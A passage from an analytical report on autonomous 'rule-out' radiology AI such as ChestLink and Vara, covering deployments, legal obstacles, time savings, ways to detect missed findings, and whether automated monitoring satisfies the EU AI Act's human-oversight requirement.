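ChestLink's pilot before certification was supervised. Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* lists pilot sites in the US, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Spain and Lithuania, and says fully autonomous use was expected to begin in early 2023.

Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes one clinic that now uses ChestLink, the city polyclinic in Kaunas. The polyclinic's occupational medicine centre examines people who are starting a job, applying for a driver's certificate or travelling abroad. If ChestLink clears the X-ray, the person can go home at once.

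The whole polyclinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, and Oxipit says ChestLink could clear 26% of them, or about 28,600. The number actually cleared must be lower if only the occupational centre uses ChestLink, but Oxipit does not say how many X-rays that centre takes.

The other clinic is Šeškinė polyclinic, which takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. According to Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, ChestLink clears about 80% of the X-rays from occupational health checks there. That is surprisingly high, given that ChestLink cleared only 27% to 36% of the normal X-rays in the three tests on past X-rays, and Oxipit's own figure for Kaunas is 40%. Oxipit does not explain the difference. People at job checks may be younger and have fewer of the harmless changes that keep the software from clearing an X-ray, or the clinic may use a looser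 threshold for clearing X-rays.

The examining doctor at Šeškinė can act on a cleared X-ray immediately. But Oxipit also says reimbursement rules still require radiologists to sign off on all reports. If the radiologist looks at the image before signing, this is not autonomous rule-out, even though the patient has already left. The clinic has not yet measured how much time the AI saves.

Leiden University Medical Centre has worked with Oxipit since 2018 but does not use ChestLink autonomously. According to Oxipit, a physician still has to validate each result before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. Leiden is also testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a first check of cleared X-rays.

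Sectra's purchase of Oxipit, completed in April 2026, may make ChestLink easier to install, though it does not remove the legal obstacles. Sectra already runs a marketplace for radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie. It says it is continuing to develop ChestLink and has turned the Oxipit team into an AI development centre. At Šeškinė, radiologists at first had to leave their usual image system to see the AI's results, and many started using the software only once it was built into that system.

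### Preventive X-rays in Moscow

In 2024, Moscow's mayor, Sergey Sobyanin, announced that AI would analyse chest X-rays at the city's outpatient clinics "without doctor involvement" from May. India Education Diary's *Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation* quotes him as saying the city takes about two million chest X-rays and fluorographies (a form of chest X-ray used in mass screening) a year, mostly for prevention.

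A favourable article in HealthManagement (2026) describes the city's system. The clinic sends the image to the AI, which labels it normal or abnormal. A normal report goes straight into the electronic record, where the doctor and the patient can see it. A radiologist reads the images labelled abnormal and reports on them within 24 hours.

In the Moscow study of May to September 2024, three AI programs labelled 315,491 exams normal. At that pace, they would label about 750,000 exams normal a year, far more than in any known use of ChestLink.

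The research does not establish that Moscow reported all 315,491 exams without a radiologist reading them, though the city may well be sending out such reports today. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) write in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* that radiologists had interpreted and reported the exams in their study, as the law requires, and that the AI's results did not affect patients' care. This may apply only to their later laboratory experiment, which reused exams from 2024. But in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev says of the original study that normal exams "potentially" need no radiologist, and that new rules should make autonomous use legitimate. The city had issued a decree in April 2024, but its title describes the project as an experiment.

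Experts later found 411 abnormal X-rays among the cleared ones, 290 of them with clinically significant findings. For *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025), two radiologists reviewed these cases with the patients' records. The largest group was 188 X-rays with shadowing that can indicate pneumonia. In 161 of these, the patient had signs of a respiratory infection. The AI missed a shadow 103 mm across in the right lung of one such patient, a 28-year-old with a fever and a productive cough.

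Bazhin and colleagues argue that doctors should have sent such patients for a diagnostic X-ray, which would have kept them out of the autonomous stream. The safety of a service meant for people without symptoms therefore depends on doctors referring patients correctly. The same problem could arise at a clinic that limits ChestLink to occupational checks.

### Why a certified device may stay unused

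A European certificate lets a company sell a device, but national law and each health service's rules determine who must read or sign a report.

UK regulations on medical radiation require every exam to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. Nash and colleagues say autonomous reporting is currently illegal because a human operator must be the final signatory of the report. They want the regulations amended once professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients have agreed on safety standards. Their conclusion that products such as ChestLink could help the UK "in the short term" therefore looks optimistic.

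Data protection law gives people the right to opt out of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and Nash and colleagues count a diagnosis among these. A hospital would have to tell patients that AI may report their X-ray, label the reports that AI produces, and have a radiologist read the X-rays of anyone who objects.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed cancer. The instructions for radiology AI usually assign responsibility for all decisions to the health professional who uses it, which makes little sense if no professional sees the image. According to Nash and colleagues, some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and there is no established framework for deciding.

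Oxipit says that Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act both require a physician at Leiden. The AI Act's oversight rules do not yet apply to medical devices, so the requirement must currently come from Dutch law.

In breast screening, the main obstacle is the programmes' guidelines, many of which assume two readers. Vara says it does not expect programmes to switch to the mode immediately and never intended them to. It acknowledges that some guidelines may not yet permit the mode, and expects the certificate to lead first to more research and a debate about those guidelines. More than 60% of Germany's screening programme already uses Vara's software, so many sites would not need a new supplier if the rules changed.

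### What patients and doctors think

There is little good evidence on whether patients would accept a report that no doctor has checked. Nash and colleagues write that 80% of respondents to a recent survey by the Royal College of Radiologists supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. But they cite a 2023 article by Borondy Kitts in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, so it is unclear who ran the survey and whom they asked. The 5% is therefore not reliable evidence of what British patients think.

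The evidence on how doctors react to the software is mostly anecdotal. At Šeškinė, some radiologists objected at first that they were already doing a great job without AI. Radiologists at Leiden worried about autonomy and liability. Oxipit says that discussion and experience with the software reduced the resistance in both places, but the company is unlikely to publish a case study about a hospital that gave up on it.

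### From cleared exams to time saved

Most researchers do not measure time saved. They assume that clearing a given share of exams removes the same share of the work, as Vasilev and colleagues note in their review of chest X-ray studies. A better estimate also needs the time that radiologists spend on the exams AI would clear:

Share of reading time saved = C × r / (C × r + 1 − C)

C is the clearance share, and r is the average reading time for a cleared exam divided by the average for any other exam. If r is 1, the share of reading time saved equals C. If cleared exams are quicker to read, r is below 1 and the saving is smaller.

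In PRAIM, the German study of Vara's mammogram software, radiologists took a mean of 39 seconds to read exams the software labelled normal and 67 seconds to read the others, so the exams labelled normal took about 58% as long.

According to Oxipit, the Leiden hospital took 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, radiologists needed 3 to 4 minutes to read each one, and ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them. At the midpoints of these ranges, radiologists would spend 315 minutes a day reading 90 X-rays, and ChestLink would clear about 16 of them. That would save 55 minutes if the 16 took as long to read as the rest. If they were quicker to read, by the ratio from PRAIM, it would save about 35 minutes, or 11% of the reading time.

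That ratio comes from mammography and may not fit chest X-rays. If a cleared chest X-ray took only 30% as long to read as the others, the saving at Leiden would fall to about 19 minutes. As long as a physician has to validate each result, that work also reduces the saving, by 8 minutes a day at 30 seconds per X-ray.

The same formula, again with a ratio of 0.58, gives these estimates for other places:

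| Software and place | Clearance share | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 5% |
| ChestLink, Leiden | 17.5% | 11% |
| Three programs, Moscow | 54.8% | 41% |
| Vara, AI group in PRAIM | 59.4% | 46% |
| qXR, Frimley | 66.7% | 54% |

At a single hospital, ChestLink could shorten one radiologist's working day but would not replace a radiologist. The saving is larger in a national screening programme. If Vara's software cleared 56.7% of the 250,000 or so screenings it processes each month, as in PRAIM, and two radiologists would otherwise have spent 39 seconds each, it would save about 3,100 hours a month. At 160 working hours a month, that equals the work of about 19 full-time radiologists. A programme that added new checks on the cleared exams would save less.

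### Shorter waits and lower costs

Faster results may help patients more than the time saved helps radiologists. In the Singapore study of Lunit's software, the AI's result was available an average of 819 minutes (about 14 hours) before the radiologist's approved report, according to Vasilev and colleagues. Nearly all of that time must have been waiting, since reading a chest X-ray takes minutes. A hospital could shorten the wait for some patients by reordering the queue, with radiologists still reading every exam.

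Vasilev and colleagues also quote an estimate that the Singapore software could free roughly 77% of radiologist time. Clearing normal X-rays could not save that much, because the software called only about 30% of the X-rays normal.

Moscow is the only place in the review with an estimate of money saved. Costs there fell by 43.7% over five months, less than the 54.8% of exams the AI cleared, partly because the city had to pay for the software. The estimate uses the cost of reporting each X-ray, so if the city pays the same for easy and difficult reports, its spending could fall by more than its radiologists' workload.

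Vasilev and colleagues in Moscow have proposed having two AI programs check each exam, with a radiologist reading it if either program finds something. They project that this would still cut costs by 40.4% and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors.

The later experiment by Bazhin and colleagues (2026) contradicts the second expectation. They ran each of the 411 missed X-rays through a second program, which caught 130 of them. Of the 290 clinically significant misses, it caught only 74, leaving 216. Results varied greatly by program. One caught more than a third of the misses it was given, while another caught none of its 53. Bazhin and colleagues warn that adding a second program could make sorting 15% to 20% less efficient, because it would also hold back exams that the first had correctly cleared.

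### How the remaining work changes

When AI removes normal exams, a larger share of what is left is abnormal. How much larger depends on the software and the patients:

| Software and place | Abnormal before clearing | Abnormal after clearing |
|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Danish hospitals | 72% | 78% |
| ChestLink, Oulu | 52% | 63% |
| qXR, Frimley | 12% | 36% |
| Vara, PRAIM (cancers found) | 0.6% | 1.4% |

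Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays could lose their sense of what normal looks like. None of these examples comes close to leaving only abnormal images. In Oulu, more than a third of the remaining X-rays would still be normal, and in PRAIM almost all the remaining mammograms would show no cancer. At Frimley, however, the share of abnormal X-rays would triple, and a radiologist might well notice.

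The software clears the most obviously normal exams, so the normal exams left for radiologists would mostly contain something that raised the software's abnormality score, such as an old scar or an awkward overlap of ribs and vessels. Knowing that the AI had not cleared these exams could add to the risk of unnecessary tests.

These arguments are not based on measurements. The Spanish screening trial AITIC cannot test them because its radiologists had AI support as well as lists with more cancers.

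Fatigue is a more predictable problem, because the average exam left for radiologists would take longer. The average reading time would rise by a third in PRAIM's AI group, from about 50 seconds to 67, but by only about 8% for chest X-rays at Leiden. A department that kept its old target for exams per hour would be asking radiologists to read harder exams faster.

Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, lists that mix in other kinds of work, and returning a random selection of cleared X-rays to radiologists. If Leiden returned one in five of its cleared X-rays, radiologists would read about three more a day and lose 7 of the 35 minutes saved.

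Trainees, however, need to see many normal exams to learn how much healthy people vary. Nash and colleagues write that some people consider it harder to recognise a normal image than to spot disease. But a member of the team at Šeškinė told Oxipit that healthy chest X-rays have "no educational value." That may be true for qualified radiologists who have already seen thousands, but not for trainees.

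Trainees at Leiden, where about half of the chest X-rays are normal, would lose little practice with normal exams. They could still see about 29 normal X-rays a day after ChestLink had cleared 16. Trainees would lose much more at a clinic where AI cleared 80% of the X-rays. Nash and colleagues propose teaching lists with selected normal exams, or having trainees report X-rays that the AI has already cleared. The second option would give trainees practice on the most clearly normal exams without making patients wait, but a senior radiologist would still have to spend time checking their work.

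## How are errors found when nobody reads the cleared exams?

These errors are hard to find. Hospitals and manufacturers can re-read a sample of cleared exams, trace patients who later fall ill, watch the software's scores for sudden changes and collect incident reports. The most informative checks, re-reading exams and tracing later diagnoses, take months or years. Scores are available within a day but reveal little about missed disease.

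### Checks that need a second reading

Radiology departments usually look for errors by comparing two opinions on the same image. Nash and colleagues point out that these discrepancy audits no longer work when radiologists have no part in the report.

Automated checks have the same problem. The Oxipit program that Topff and colleagues used to look for missed findings needs a radiologist's report to compare with the image, and X-rays cleared by ChestLink don't have one.

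Vara has also relied on radiologists' opinions. Vara's *The Difference is in the Data* describes quarterly meetings at which the company and each radiologist review the radiologist's disagreements with the AI and check them against biopsy results. Cleared exams produce no such disagreements because no radiologist reads them. Oxipit and hospitals likewise have nothing to compare at their audit meetings unless someone reads the cleared X-rays.

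There are few published reports of hospitals' practical experience monitoring radiology AI of any kind, according to *State of the AI* by Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose employer, the Mayo Clinic, has put 17 algorithms into use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, and often dependent on knowing the right answer for each exam.

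### Re-reading a random sample

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal. This is the most direct substitute for the missing human read, but misses are so rare that the sample has to be large to find them.

Suppose 0.5% of cleared X-rays are usually abnormal, as in the Oulu test of ChestLink, and a hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles to 1%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The number of cleared exams to re-read is approximately:

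n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the usual rate and p₁ is the higher one. The formula gives a sample of about 1,600 exams. Radiologists would expect to find 8 misses in that sample at the usual rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and 13 or more would trigger the alarm. When misses are this few, the formula slightly underestimates the sample needed, and an exact calculation gives a somewhat larger one.

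| Usual miss rate among cleared exams | Exams to re-read to notice a doubling | To notice a rise of half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (ChestLink, Oulu) | 1,600 | 5,700 |
| 0.15% (ChestLink, Birmingham, clinically significant only) | 5,300 | 19,000 |
| 0.055% (Transpara, AITIC) | 14,600 | 52,000 |
| 0.017% (Vara, PRAIM) | 47,000 | 168,000 |

A large hospital could re-read enough chest X-rays for the smallest of these samples, which is 1,600. Birmingham would have just under 15,000 cleared X-rays a year, so re-reading one in five would reach that number in about six months. At the same rate, Leiden, where ChestLink could clear about 16 X-rays a day, would need almost a year and a half.

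Sampling is much harder for mammography. An average site in PRAIM screened about 1,900 women a month, and the software labelled about 1,100 of their exams normal. To reach a sample of 14,600, radiologists there would have to re-read all of those exams for 13 months, which would defeat the purpose of clearing them. Sites can pool their samples, but pooling hides faults at individual sites. If the miss rate doubled at one of 12 equally large sites, the overall rate would rise by only 8%.

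Radiologists also miss some cancers. In AITIC, a single reader would probably have noticed only about 6 of the 11 cancers in cleared exams. If one reader checked the sample, it would need to include about 27,000 exams instead of 14,600. Cancers that no reader can see on the image would still go uncounted.

A department could mix the sample, unmarked, into the ordinary worklist, so that the software's verdict does not influence the radiologist.

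It could also re-read more of the exams that scored just below the threshold. In the US simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, the rate of net misses was more than three times as high among exams scoring between 0.05 and 0.20 as among those scoring below 0.05. But the sample still needs some exams with very low scores, because the Malmö simulation showed that software can miss an obvious cancer.

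### Waiting for later diagnoses

A missed cancer is usually diagnosed eventually. A screening programme can match its cleared exams with a cancer registry to find women who were later diagnosed, and Vara says its monitoring already has such a link. This can reveal cancers that a second reader would also have missed.

The main disadvantage of counting interval cancers is the delay. If screening is every two years, the count for mammograms cleared in October 2026 cannot be complete before October 2028.

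The number of interval cancers after AI-cleared exams also needs to be compared with the number under human reading, because many interval cancers follow exams that radiologists would have passed as normal. In the Norwegian study of about a million exams, 625 interval cancers followed the 70% of exams with the lowest AI scores, even though two radiologists had read each exam. If nobody had read these exams, and the 107 cancers that radiologists caught in them had all become interval cancers, the rate for this group would have risen from 0.88 to 1.03 per 1,000 exams.

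By the same formula as before, detecting that rise would take about 250,000 cleared exams. An average PRAIM site would need 19 years to clear that many, so only a national programme or a manufacturer with many sites could use interval cancers to detect it.

A single site can still learn from individual cases by having radiologists review the cleared mammogram and assess whether the cancer was visible, as the Malmö panel did. They will tend to judge the software harshly, because a tumour is easier to see once its position is known.

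Chest X-rays have no next screening round to end the follow-up period. A hospital could search for later CT scans, admissions and lung cancer diagnoses, but a patient may go elsewhere for care, and pneumonia found a month later may have developed after the X-ray. In his interview with Oxipit about the Birmingham test, Aditya Kale says it can be difficult to follow patients long enough to see an effect.

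### Watching the scores for drift

The software scores every exam, so staff can see the share of exams it clears and the distribution of scores the same day, without a radiologist. A sudden change in either may be a sign of drift, a gradual or abrupt loss of accuracy as conditions change. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, imaging protocols, patient populations and image reconstruction methods as possible causes. It recommends "stop rules" for when a hospital must suspend the software.

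Any such rule has to allow for chance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a manufacturing method that sets limits around the normal range of a measurement and treats anything outside them as a warning. Factories often put the limits three standard deviations from the average. At an average PRAIM site, with about 90 exams per working day and 57% of them labelled normal, the daily limits for that percentage would be about 41% and 72%. Only a drastic fault would push it outside them in a day. Over a month, the limits would narrow to about 53% and 60%.

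A steady clearance share is almost no evidence of how many cancers the software misses. If the number of cancers in cleared exams had doubled in AITIC, the software would have cleared 11 more exams out of 31,301, and the clearance share would have risen from 63.63% to 63.67%.

The share of exams cleared can also move in a misleading direction. At a clinic where 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, a program with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30% would clear 24.2% of them. If a winter wave of pneumonia raised the abnormal share to 30%, the program would clear only 21.3%, which looks safer. But the false omission rate, the share of cleared X-rays that are actually abnormal, would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%, although the software works as before.

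A second AI program could check each cleared exam as it arrives. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using a group of models to check software that looks for bleeding in the skull. In the Moscow experiment on chest X-rays, however, a second program caught fewer than a third of the first one's misses.

### Relying on incident reports

Incident reports are the cheapest of these checks and probably the weakest. Someone has to connect a late diagnosis with an earlier image, find out that no radiologist read that image, and decide to file a report. Nash and colleagues think such reports are unlikely to be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. They still want local and national systems for collecting reports, which could reveal patterns that staff at one hospital would never see.

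Based on Birmingham's figures, ChestLink might make about 22 clinically significant errors a year there. If staff reported one in ten, the hospital would receive about two reports a year, and a rise to four could easily be due to chance.

The workflow proposed by Nash and colleagues lets referring doctors ask a radiologist to review a chest X-ray that the software has cleared. Hospitals could find errors faster through these requests, especially if they recorded how often the radiologist disagreed with the software. Breast screening has no equivalent way to find errors.

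Manufacturers must also monitor their devices after sale, but some neglect this duty. *Navigating uncharted waters* (Potočnik and Fujs, 2025) reports that Dutch inspectors found inadequate monitoring at all 13 manufacturers they visited in 2023 and 2024, and that nearly half had no monitoring plan. Those companies made low-risk devices, so the result may not apply to Oxipit or Vara, whose devices need a notified body's approval.

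The European Commission has proposed relaxing some of these duties. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), manufacturers of Class IIb devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first year, instead of annually, and would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents.

### How Vara's ATMON works

ATMON, the safety system behind Vara's new certificate, is short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. Vara's certification announcement and its chief executive's post describe four steps:

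1. ATMON sets a threshold for each screening site.
2. While the software is in use, ATMON tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system, "daily performance signals", and the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
3. It compares these signals with limits that Vara has defined.
4. If they move outside the limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists.

Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares this to an autopilot that alerts the pilot when to take over. The comparison makes ATMON sound somewhat better than it is, because a pilot learns very quickly whether the plane is off course. ATMON's signals arrive at very different speeds, and the earliest ones are the least informative about missed cancers. The table gives rough estimates for a site the size of those in PRAIM. Its last two rows are checks that Vara does not list as part of ATMON.

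| Signal | When it becomes useful | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or technical fault | Same day | Errors on familiar, working equipment |
| Clearance share and scores | A day for a large jump, a month for a smaller one | A few extra missed cancers |
| Recall rate | Days to weeks | Cancers in cleared exams, since nobody recalls those women |
| Cancer detection rate | Months, after biopsies | Anything but a large fall |
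| Re-reading a random sample | A year or more | Cancers the radiologist does not notice |
| Interval cancers | Two years or more | Which cancers a radiologist would have caught |

The detection rate should be interpreted with particular caution, because it measures missed cancers only indirectly. Radiologists at an average PRAIM site found about 12 cancers a month. If a fault cut that to six, the fall would probably be clear from two months of results. But if the miss rate among cleared exams doubled in a programme like Córdoba's, detection would drop only from about 7.3 to 6.9 per 1,000. Noticing that drop would require data from about 360,000 screened women, more than 11 times as many as in AITIC.

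ATMON is therefore a plausible safeguard against a sudden breakdown, such as a scanner update that makes cancers score much lower. No public evidence suggests that it would detect a slow rise in missed cancers at a single site.

Vara has not published the limits in either document. It also does not explain what the "daily performance signals" are, how often ATMON has returned a site to full reading, or how quickly ATMON detects a deliberately introduced fault. The notified body may have seen all of this information.

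It is also unclear what happens to exams that the software clears after a fault starts but before the alarm. An average PRAIM site would have about 250 of these exams in a week. Returning to full reading protects only women screened afterwards, so someone would have to re-read those 250 exams to protect the women who have already had a normal result.

During the seven years of monitoring behind ATMON, radiologists could read every exam, so Vara could learn which exams labelled normal contained a cancer the radiologists had caught. A site that adopts rule-out stops producing that information.

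Vara's best source of evidence may be its other customers, where radiologists will still read the exams that the software labels "normal". At PRAIM's rates, about 142,000 of the screenings that Vara processes each month would get that label, and radiologists would find about 24 cancers among them. A doubling to 48 would be obvious within about a month of the biopsy results. Vara could use these sites to check each new version of its software, but they could not reveal a fault that affected only an autonomous site. There would also be fewer of them as more sites adopted rule-out.

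### The audit of ChestLink in Birmingham

Before a hospital relies on the software, auditors can also study the kinds of error it makes. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for this, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. Kale leads such audits at University Hospital Birmingham. Two of the method's designers, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, also worked on the ChestLink validation that Kale and colleagues presented in 2025.

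The audit has five stages:

- In scoping, the auditors define what the software is for and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
- In mapping, they trace the path from image to treatment and list what could go wrong at each point.
- They then collect the data, earlier test results and, if possible, the software itself.
- In testing, they look for patterns among the errors, compare groups of patients, and try to provoke failures with difficult or altered images.
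- In reflection, they decide what to change and when to repeat the audit.

The aim is to find failure modes, which are errors that recur under particular conditions. Several missed tumours behind the heart would be a failure mode, whereas a single miss could be chance. A hospital usually can't correct the software, but Liu and colleagues note that it can add human oversight, restrict the software's use or withdraw it. For example, it could send every X-ray from one type of scanner to a radiologist.

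Auditors decide which risks to deal with first by scoring each risk for severity, frequency and how likely staff are to detect the failure before it does harm. In an earlier audit of software for hip fractures, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The auditors left out the detection score because staff doing their normal work could not easily detect most of the failures. Failures would be even harder to detect in cleared exams. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and cannot show that software is safe.

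The Birmingham team's review of disagreements between ChestLink and the original reports covers part of the testing stage. AuntMinnie reports 15 clinically significant disagreements without naming the findings, and Kale's interview does not describe any failure modes. These accounts therefore do not show whether the 15 had anything in common, which is what a hospital would most need to know before deciding which patients to exclude.

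A similar study of another product, Annalise's software, gives some idea of what to expect. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran the software silently at five NHS hospital sites for a year, while staff reported all 63,083 X-rays as usual. The software classified 12,422 as normal, but the reports appeared to describe an abnormality in roughly 750 of those. Reviewers excluded 412 labelling errors, so more than half of these apparent misses seem to have been mistakes by the program that sorted the reports. The reviewers judged 31 of the remaining misses clinically significant.

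Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped other structures. Storey and colleagues reported significant misses in 0.05% of all the X-rays. Among those the software classified as normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

Both studies depended on reports that would not exist once the software worked alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that places that do not routinely record the right answer use weaker evidence, such as adverse event registers and user feedback.

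They also want developers to let hospitals test the software on their own cases. A hospital could keep a few hundred X-rays with confirmed abnormalities and run them through ChestLink after every update. If ChestLink cleared none of 300, its sensitivity on similar cases would be at least about 99%, by the rule of three. The test would reveal a change in the software within a day, but not a change in the hospital's scanners or patients.

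### Does monitoring count as human oversight?

Vara says ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Muff writes that the Act requires a human to stay "on the loop", which usually means supervising a system without approving each result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to notice unusual behaviour, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article does not require a person to check every mammogram, so autonomous rule-out could comply with the Act.

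ATMON could contribute to that oversight by raising alarms and returning a site to full reading, but it is software, not a human overseer. Compliance would also depend on who receives the warnings, whether they understand them and whether they can stop the system themselves. The power to reverse a result is of little use for a single cleared exam, because nobody looks at the exam and so has a reason to intervene. Vara's two documents do not explain how its customers would handle any of this.

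No regulator can yet have tested the claim against this duty, because it doesn't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* puts the original date a year earlier. The EU postponed it in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

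The details may change before then. According to the data and digital chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already offers equal or better protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further, making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.
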